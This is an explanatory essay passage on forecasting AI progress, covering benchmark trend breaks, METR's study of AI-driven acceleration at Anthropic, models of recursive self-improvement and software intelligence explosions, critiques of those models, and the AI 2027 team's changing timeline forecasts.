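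But a second switch between straight lines would also match it, and chance might explain it too. The confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score runs from 151.5 to 158.4. If the true score was near the top of that range, the gain was about 16 points and needs no new explanation. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average.

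Nostalgebraist favors the explanation that each company sped up once. On this view, Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI, doubled its speed and took the lead. The record then shows two breaks because it follows whichever company is ahead. If each company has only one such change to make, the overall speed should settle at the new level instead of continuing to double.

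The table above supports the claim about Anthropic, whose speed rose from 14 points a year to 25. It gives less support to the claim about OpenAI. GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are at most eleven months apart, so OpenAI's speed rose from 15 points a year to at least 18. Errors in the two scores could account for this modest rise, but one would expect a fall if OpenAI's gains from reasoning were running out.

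Nostalgebraist was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which uses a version of the index called AECI. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models in several ways. A jump with Mythos followed by a line about 1.6 times as steep fits well, and so does a line 1.7 times as steep that begins ten weeks after the first Mythos model. METR had argued against a jump alone.

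Dprkay observes that a series of straight lines on the index, each steeper than the last, amounts to super-exponential growth of the time horizon. Each line represents exponential growth of the horizon, and repeated switches to faster exponentials eventually outgrow any single one. For a forecast, whether progress follows one accelerating curve or a chain of steady ones may therefore matter less than how soon the next switch comes. Dprkay also cautions that the error bars are large enough for the bend to be noise, and that benchmark designers react so closely to new models that the index may tend to produce straight lines however fast the models improve.

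### Tasks with and without a clear right answer

The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration mostly test programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answers. METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America, some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, they were asked to design new tests of AI, but METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

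This is evidence that reinforcement learning causes the fast trend, and it limits what the trend covers. But weak results at one date don't show how fast judgement is improving. It could be improving just as fast from a lower level, and we would need repeated measurements to find out.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does the companies' own work. He compared 80% horizons, the length of task at which an AI succeeds four times out of five. Converting the best ECI score of 1 September 2026 into a METR-style horizon gave 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon for work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon for work at Google (about 9 minutes).

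The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, and it looks high. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have had to double about every 45 days, twice as fast as METR's steepest trend, which doubles every 89 days. On that trend, it would have reached five to six hours. The gap to OpenAI's figure would then be nearly thirtyfold, which is still very large.

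Real work also includes requests that nobody could complete, such as a search for a bug that does not exist. If more than one request in five is impossible, even a perfect AI has no 80% horizon. METR checks its tasks to remove such cases. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. Another objection he discusses is that Anthropic, which has published much less of this kind of data, may be far ahead of the other two.

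A constant gap between tests and real work would not change the shape of the curve. If real horizons were always a thirtieth of measured ones, they would double just as often but reach any given length about five doublings later, which is about 15 months if each doubling takes 89 days. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon for real work rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a separate curve for real work.

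## Is AI speeding up its own development?

The recent bend in Anthropic's scores could be noise, a late start on reinforcement learning, or the first effect of AI doing research on AI. If better models speed up the work that produces better models, progress should keep accelerating for as long as this feedback is strong enough. A fitted curve alone is no reason to expect that, because it describes only past progress and the trend could stop at any time.

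Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI speeding up its own development. Ord applies it to everything from people doing almost all the work with a little help from AI to AI doing all of it. In that sense it has already begun, and the dispute is about how strong the effect is.

### One trip round the loop

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips. More efficient software lets those chips run more AI researchers, who then make the software even more efficient. But the easy improvements come first, so each one takes more work than the last.

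Jones's research equation contains both effects. With labour again equal to computing power C times software efficiency A, the relative growth rate of A is

(dA/dt)/A = δC^λ A^(λ−β).

Each doubling of efficiency, A, multiplies its growth rate by 2^λ because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β because ideas are harder to find. With C fixed, growth therefore speeds up only if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.8, each doubling raises the growth rate by 23% when β is 0.5, but lowers it by 13% when β is 1.

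Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, because A measures how many researchers the chips can run and ignores how clever they are. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. However, nobody knows how much research a more intelligent model would add, so the equation leaves out the rising intelligence that gave Good's "intelligence explosion" its name.

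### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, measure the strength of the loop by its returns, meaning the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In Jones's equation, steady growth requires the gain from extra labour to offset the growing difficulty of ideas:

λ × growth rate of labour = β × growth rate of software.

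The returns are therefore λ/β. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, research labour grows at the same rate as software efficiency, so progress accelerates if the returns are above 1.

A toy model starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers.

| | Progress fizzles | Progress explodes |
|---|---|---|
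| Papers needed for each doubling | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Researchers at work | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Months each doubling takes | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |
| Returns | 0.63 | 1.7 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the explosive case the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the doubling times add up to only eight months. If each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the last, the returns would be 1 and software would keep doubling every two months.

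To estimate the real returns, Eth and Davidson compared past software progress with the growth of research effort. Their central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Their estimates were 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for reinforcement learning. They put the returns at roughly 1 to 4 after allowing for gains not counted in these figures, such as new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments and the researchers in their scenario would not.

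Values in that range imply very different futures. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With returns of 0.5, each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so software improves eightfold in seven months and needs another eight months for the next doubling. With returns of 2, each doubling is 29% shorter than the last, and the modeled software level reaches infinity in under three and a half months.

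Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the data too weak to settle the matter. Counting papers on language models, for example, misses ideas that came from research on images. They also estimated the returns from OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers, which gives about 0.96. More importantly, they separated researchers from the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If a 1% increase in experimental computing power raises research output by ε%, and a 1% increase in labour raises it by (1 − ε)%, the returns at fixed computing power become

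(1 − ε) × λ/β.

They put ε at about two thirds, which divides all their estimates by three. The estimate of 0.96 falls to about 0.32, far below the threshold.

Computing power is unlikely to stay fixed, though. In Ho and Whitfill's inputs, it grows at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and software efficiency grows at 1.1, so efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months. If AI took over all the research and computing power kept growing at 1.3, the same equation would settle at a software growth rate of about 1.8, or a doubling about every four and a half months. The feedback loop would be too weak to cause an explosion, but progress would still move from one exponential to a faster one.

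According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an explosion requires sufficiently high returns, and research labour and experiments must easily substitute for each other. The paper's baseline estimate finds that they do. A second estimate, which allows for experiments growing along with the leading models, finds that adding more of one is nearly useless without adding more of the other. If the second estimate is right, extra AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips.

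### METR's study of Anthropic

Those estimates come from the period before AI did much research. METR's study of Anthropic looked at whether AI was already speeding up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a small team at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

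The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
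| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace. He argues that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Adding the latest of these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

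METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it by 20%. METR thinks that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

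Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other developers. They cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which are needed to estimate how much AI is speeding up its own development. METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

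Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes its judgement more credible because it was not confirming its own forecast. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic, a conflict of interest that makes the judgement less credible, but that person declined the offer and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. The AECI comparison is good evidence that Anthropic's measured progress has sped up, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement for the claim that AI caused most of the speedup.

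### From twice the pace to superintelligence

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from METR's result how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument depends on five assumptions.

1. **AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress.** This accepts both METR's estimate of the speed-up and its judgement about the cause.
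2. **Software has to account for all of the speed-up.** A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add, and training compute is not growing any faster than before. If software used to supply half of all progress, its pace must have tripled. If it supplied two thirds, its pace must have risen 2.5-fold. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using a range of 2 to 3.
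3. **Labour and experiments matter equally.** The pace of software progress then rises with the square root of research labour, so two to three times the pace takes four to nine times the labour.
4. **Ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up.** Sustaining the new pace takes a growing amount of labour, so by now the increase may have to be about tenfold.
5. **The speed-up compounds.** Better models make researchers faster still, and those researchers then produce the next models sooner.

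Cotra compares the tenfold increase to every researcher at Anthropic having ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in one another's way. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12-fold, close to the tenfold figure. But such estimates can be badly wrong. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

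The tenfold figure also depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. With the all-developer estimate of 1.4, the square-root rule gives only about a threefold increase in labour. If experiments account for two thirds of research output, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, Cotra's range of four to nine becomes 8 to 27.

If the fifth assumption holds, a faster pace leads to an explosion. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation then implies superintelligence within a year. How soon it would come depends on how much progress it takes to double the pace again. The table below starts at twice the old pace, and its unit of progress is the amount made in one year at the old pace. It assumes that the pace rises smoothly and that each later doubling takes the same amount of progress.

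| Progress needed for each doubling of the pace | Progress in the next 12 months | Pace becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year's worth | Infinite | 9 months |
| 2 years' worth | 3.4 years' worth | 17 months |
| 4 years' worth | 2.5 years' worth | 35 months |
| The pace never doubles again | 2 years' worth | Never |

Only the first row clearly leads to an explosion within a year. The pace has doubled only once in METR's public figures, which is not enough to tell which row is right.

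Cotra's other assumptions also imply that the next doubling will be harder. If software used to supply half of all progress, doubling the overall pace took about nine times the original labour. Quadrupling the old pace would require software to improve seven times as fast as it originally did, which takes 49 times the original labour, even if ideas get no harder to find. AI would therefore have to multiply the researchers' current output more than fivefold to double the pace again. That could happen, since the models are improving quickly, but the large increase in labour that Cotra infers also suggests that extra labour achieves little while computing power grows only as before.

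### Which part of the loop is strong?

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds strong support in METR's study for the conclusion that AI will soon automate all AI research, and moderate support for the conclusion that progress will keep accelerating after that. People often draw these conclusions together, but he assesses them separately. He examines the feedback loop between AI and AI research in three stages.

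For AI to speed up its own development, better models have to provide more research labour. Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of progress on the index has come with a very large increase in labour.

The extra labour then has to increase total research effort, even though experiments also need chips. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the extreme view that more labour barely helps. But Davidson thinks a milder bottleneck is more plausible, one that would stop the speed-up at several times today's pace, and METR's result doesn't test that. He also worries that some algorithms work only at larger scales, in which case researchers would find fewer of them once scale stopped growing.

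Finally, the research effort has to produce better models. If some of the acceleration came from progress being easier than expected, this stage is a little stronger than Davidson had thought. He notes that someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of this stage even more, unless hiring or experimental computing power also sped up.

The strength of the loop is roughly the product of its three stages. If 10% better software provides 10% more labour, but that labour adds only 3% to research effort, then progress keeps accelerating only if each 1% of extra research effort improves software by more than about 3%. The loop can therefore be weak even with a large speed-up in labour.

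Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but that "it could still go either way". In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he had earlier estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

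### Arguments that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI helps to improve AI but estimates that this feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If so, each improvement now leads to a further one only a tenth to a fifth as large, so AI would keep adding to progress but the feedback from each gain would die out. For example, a gain of 10 points would lead to another 1 or 2, then at most 0.4, and so on, for a total of about 11 to 12.5.

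Naam argues that companies already need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace of progress, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. AI's output could then increase greatly while progress stayed steady, much as chip companies employed ever more researchers to keep Moore's law going. Naam also expects real research to be harder for AI than benchmarks suggest.

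Naam wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's study, published six weeks later, is direct evidence against that claim, at least for Anthropic's measured progress. It is weaker evidence against his argument about resources, because one year at a faster pace doesn't show that the pace can rise again. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Naam also warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

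In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally against the claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave human intelligence far behind. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect the acceleration to stop early.

Good ideas get harder to find, but research can still bring high returns. Bloom and colleagues found that the research needed to double the density of computer chips has risen 18-fold since the early 1970s, or just over four doublings of effort. Chip density doubled about 21 times over roughly the same period, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of density. If software research had returns like that, and AI could do all of it without running short of chips for experiments, the loop would easily be strong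 enough to accelerate progress. Rising difficulty weakens the loop, but whether it prevents acceleration depends on how large the returns to research are.

Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI makes 90% of a research project infinitely fast and the other 10% takes as long as before, the project goes only ten times faster. Experiments, training runs and chip production could all be part of that 10%. Eth and Davidson reply that researchers can learn from smaller experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also catch errors before an experiment starts and end the experiment as soon as the result is clear.

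Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can cut a training run to a third of its length and still use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. But this works only while efficiency keeps rising quickly, and Ord expects training rounds to reach a minimum length.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess. This argument is weaker, because progress in chess is linear only on the logarithmic Elo scale.

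Defenders of the singularity also make philosophical arguments, such as David Chalmers's suggestion that a more intelligent system would be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Thorstad objects that these defenders give too little reason to expect this relationship to last through many generations of machines. METR's study provides some of the evidence he asks for, but it covers one company over about a year, and most of its evidence remains secret. Thorstad's doubts about sustained acceleration don't rule out a burst that makes progress several times faster and then ends.

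### An explosion as a change of growth curve

Ord describes what such a burst could look like. He divides it into four phases, which he numbers from zero:

0. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds of improvement get shorter, so the growth rate rises. Growth is super-exponential.
2. AI does all the research and the rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
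3. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the fast exponential turns out to have been the early part of an S-curve.

Suppose capability doubles in every round. The first round takes a year, and each later one is 20% shorter until rounds reach a minimum length of one month. Without that minimum, capability would become infinite after five years. With the minimum, the first 12 rounds take four years and eight months, and capability rises about 4,000-fold. It then doubles every month. If capability has a ceiling of a billion times its starting level, it passes its inflection point about a year and a half after the monthly doublings begin, then levels off.

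Ord notes that the growth rate rises more and more slowly towards the end of the super-exponential phase, as it settles at its new level. He considers this sequence quite plausible but not inevitable. Different gains per round would give different curves, and a strong bottleneck could stop the acceleration long before AI did all the research.

The sequence resembles Hanson's transitions between growth modes. Feedback would raise the growth rate until limits on generation time stopped it from rising further. An intelligence explosion would then be another, possibly enormous, step from one growth curve to the next.

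If METR is right about the cause, Anthropic has entered the period of rising growth rates. Its published data can't show how long that period will last, because the pace has doubled only once, and at that point a brief rise to a slightly faster exponential would look the same as the start of a much larger explosion.

The height of the final plateau is just as uncertain. Ord lists possible ceilings set by the available training data, neural networks, silicon chips or the limits of intelligence itself. New data or a different kind of algorithm or chip could start another curve, but nothing could raise a ceiling set by intelligence itself.

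## How have forecasters chosen between one curve and several?

Forecasters have to publish dates before the data can show which curve is right, so they either pick one curve or give each of several curves a probability. The team behind AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that starts in April 2025 and has AI becoming superintelligent in 2027, has published an unusually full record of such choices. *Introducing AI 2027* says that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, still considered 2027 the most likely year, but that his median had already moved to 2028. It suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

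### Three paths for one trend

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) supplied the scenario's dates by estimating when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". By their definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Their simpler method extended METR's time horizon at 80% success, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months. From there, the horizon could follow one of three paths.

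| Each doubling takes | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| The same time | 45% | 50% | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 10% more time than the last | 10% | 10% | February 2031 | March 2039 |

Jurkovic's median requirement for a superhuman coder was a horizon of 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was ten years. The dates in the table follow from the starting horizon and doubling time alone. The full model also included AI speeding up research, and both forecasters' medians for this method were in 2027.

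On the first path, if the first doubling takes a time T, then n doublings take

T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10T(1 − 0.9^n).

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so all the doublings together take 10T, or ten times the first doubling time. Here that is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. An exponential with the same first doubling time doubles only ten times in that period. The path with shrinking doubling times is the same as the power law with r of about 1.15.

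With only a year of data, forecasters could hardly have told the first two paths apart. After 12 months, the horizon is 95 minutes on the exponential path and 115 minutes on the path with the singularity.

### titotal's critique and the reply

A computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The model's singularity date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction in each later one, so the starting horizon doesn't affect it. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median was 2035.

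titotal also found little reason for the figure of 10%, which the model treated as certain. It implies that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes only about 60% as much progress as going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects.

Even the path with constant doubling times wasn't exponential in the end, because the model sped up research on every path. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

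The team began its second method by fitting an S-curve to scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic set the curve's ceiling themselves, a third above their estimate for the best human experts. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fitted curve had almost levelled off already. The simulations used neither curve, because each forecaster entered his own estimate of when AI would master the benchmark.

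In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the forecasters argued that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, so by their reasoning the first would have taken 16 years, and the singularity would be 163 years away. But their argument doesn't support the 10% figure.

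Lifland and his colleagues gave two reasons to expect super-exponential growth in general. First, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length should have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. Second, very long tasks depend on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on one-year tasks should carry over to two-year tasks. The first reason implies a singularity at some point, but it doesn't establish whether doublings start getting easier at a horizon of one hour or one century. Lifland himself guessed that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and he conceded that his formula was too aggressive for short horizons.

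They also admitted a bug in the code, which was supposed to make research 1.87 times as fast by the halfway point to a superhuman coder but made it 3.06 times as fast. Fixing this delayed the median by nine months. All the corrections, including some from another critic, moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Still, the team now wanted to give super-exponential growth a probability above 45%.

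### From time horizons to coding speed

The team's next model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), forecasts when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The horizon now depends on effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) rather than on the date, so the curve can bend down if chips or money run short and up if AI speeds up research. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, more because of better modelling than new evidence.

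The dates then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 after new models and METR's revised tasks showed faster growth. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time.

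By August, the team had come to distrust the time horizon as the basis for its dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the horizon of a superhuman coder had run from one month to 1,200 years, a span of nearly 14 doublings, which would take more than five years at 4.5 months each. People also disagreed about whether the horizon was growing super-exponentially, which could change the forecast enormously.

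The choice of tasks adds to the problem. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of four. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of METR's November update that capabilities were "getting harder to measure".

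The team therefore added two other methods. The one it trusts most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so that no help counts as zero. The wait is then

doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. The date is only moderately sensitive to the starting uplift. Starting from 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considered credible, moves it to spring 2030. Starting from 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, moves it to September 2027.

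In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve, yet uplift grows faster than exponentially. In a simplified case where AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, uplift is 1/(1 − s). That is 2 when AI does half the work, 10 at 90%, 20 at 95% and infinite at 100%. The team sets the S-curve's ceiling above 100% because it expects AI to be able to do every coding task eventually. According to a footnote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, progress should look exponential for some time and turn super-exponential only as an Automated Coder approaches.

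The other new method relies on revenue. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and extended that relationship to the revenue it expected once coding was fully automated. Each forecaster then used a weighted mixture of the three methods, giving uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the parameters for each, and the team admitted that it might have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

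| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone in the last row is harder than the others, because a superhuman AI researcher would replace a company's human researchers as well as its programmers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in response to METR's study of Anthropic. They took the study to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. They used several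 methods to work out new dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight line through AI's recent gains in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

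The first method assumes no further acceleration, so a steeper straight line is enough to bring the date into 2027 without a singularity. The last method gives the earliest date, but it relies on a model that had just failed a test. The team kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up had happened, and these are a good guide only if the rest of the model is right. When the team also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

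In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting to the study, since AI companies had been describing a similar pace for months.

### Do forecasters expect the bend too early?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and wrote the text of the AI 2027 scenario, argued in May 2026 that people are too quick to predict the end of a trend. He gave three examples. For years, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed additions of solar power levelling off, while actual additions kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they then kept falling at the same pace. Ge and colleagues fitted a curve with a plateau to METR's data, and new models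 exceeded that plateau shortly afterwards.

These cases show that experts can predict a slowdown years too early, but not how often they do, because Alexander chose them as famous mistakes. The opposite mistake is also easy to find. Von Foerster's population curve and the forecasts for particle colliders extended trends that later slowed.

Alexander also offers a rule for trends that nobody understands, known as Lindy's law: expect a trend to last about as long again as it has lasted already. To derive it, suppose we come across a trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that is T years old will end within the next s years if that share is above T/(T + s), so the probability is

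s/(T + s).

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old. The rule therefore gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that it ends within two years. In his geyser example, the rule gives an 86% chance of an eruption within the hour if the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, and a chance of about one in 900 million if it last erupted 100,000 years ago.

Under this rule, the trend has a 50% chance of lasting at least another seven years. Seven years is therefore the median, though Alexander calls it the average. The average is infinite, because a few extremely long-lived trends raise it without limit.

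The 22% depends heavily on when the trend began.

| Starting point | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gains in computing per dollar, 1960s | About 60 years | 3% |
| GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Alexander's choice, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| The ECI's breakpoint, April 2024 | 2 years | 49% |

Alexander writes that time should be measured from the last change in the trend's shape. If the 2024 breakpoint is real, his rule supports the last row. A change of shape can also be a speed-up, as it was in 2024, so none of these percentages is the probability of a plateau.

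The formula also assumes that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. If the exponent is a, a trend that has lasted T years has a 1 − (T/(T + s))^a chance of ending within the next s years. The chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within the next two years is therefore 12% if a is ½ and 40% if a is 2. Alexander says he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

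Some things also become more likely to end with age. The rule would give a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180, which we reject because we know how people age. We also know something about AI's limits. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is most of what the world economy now produces. If this growth was three years old by then, in December 2025, the age rule would give it a one-in-three chance of lasting those six years, which is far too high.

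Alexander accepts that understanding the process is better for forecasting than using its age. He criticizes people who predict a plateau without either offering a model of compute, data or algorithms or using the age rule.

### Forecasting the inputs and the new methods

The strongest argument for several curves starts with a model in which the forecaster estimates how long each input can keep growing and, separately, how often new methods arrive, instead of extending one trend line for capability.

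*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, divides the growth of effective compute into three parts. Each year, better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these increase effective compute about 11-fold a year, which the report rounds down to tenfold.

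Each part can slow down for its own reasons. If spending stopped growing and the other two continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the line would become 38% less steep but not level off. The actual slowdown could be larger, because researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of good training data may be easier to overcome, because AI can learn from data it generates by acting in simulations and in the real world.

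This approach has a mixed record. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes Alexander's review of earlier forecasts by Cotra and Davidson. Both forecasts were close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of computing, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But they expected algorithms, the part that depends most on new ideas, to improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold gain, and 200% a year to a 243-fold gain. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of a single image-recognition task.

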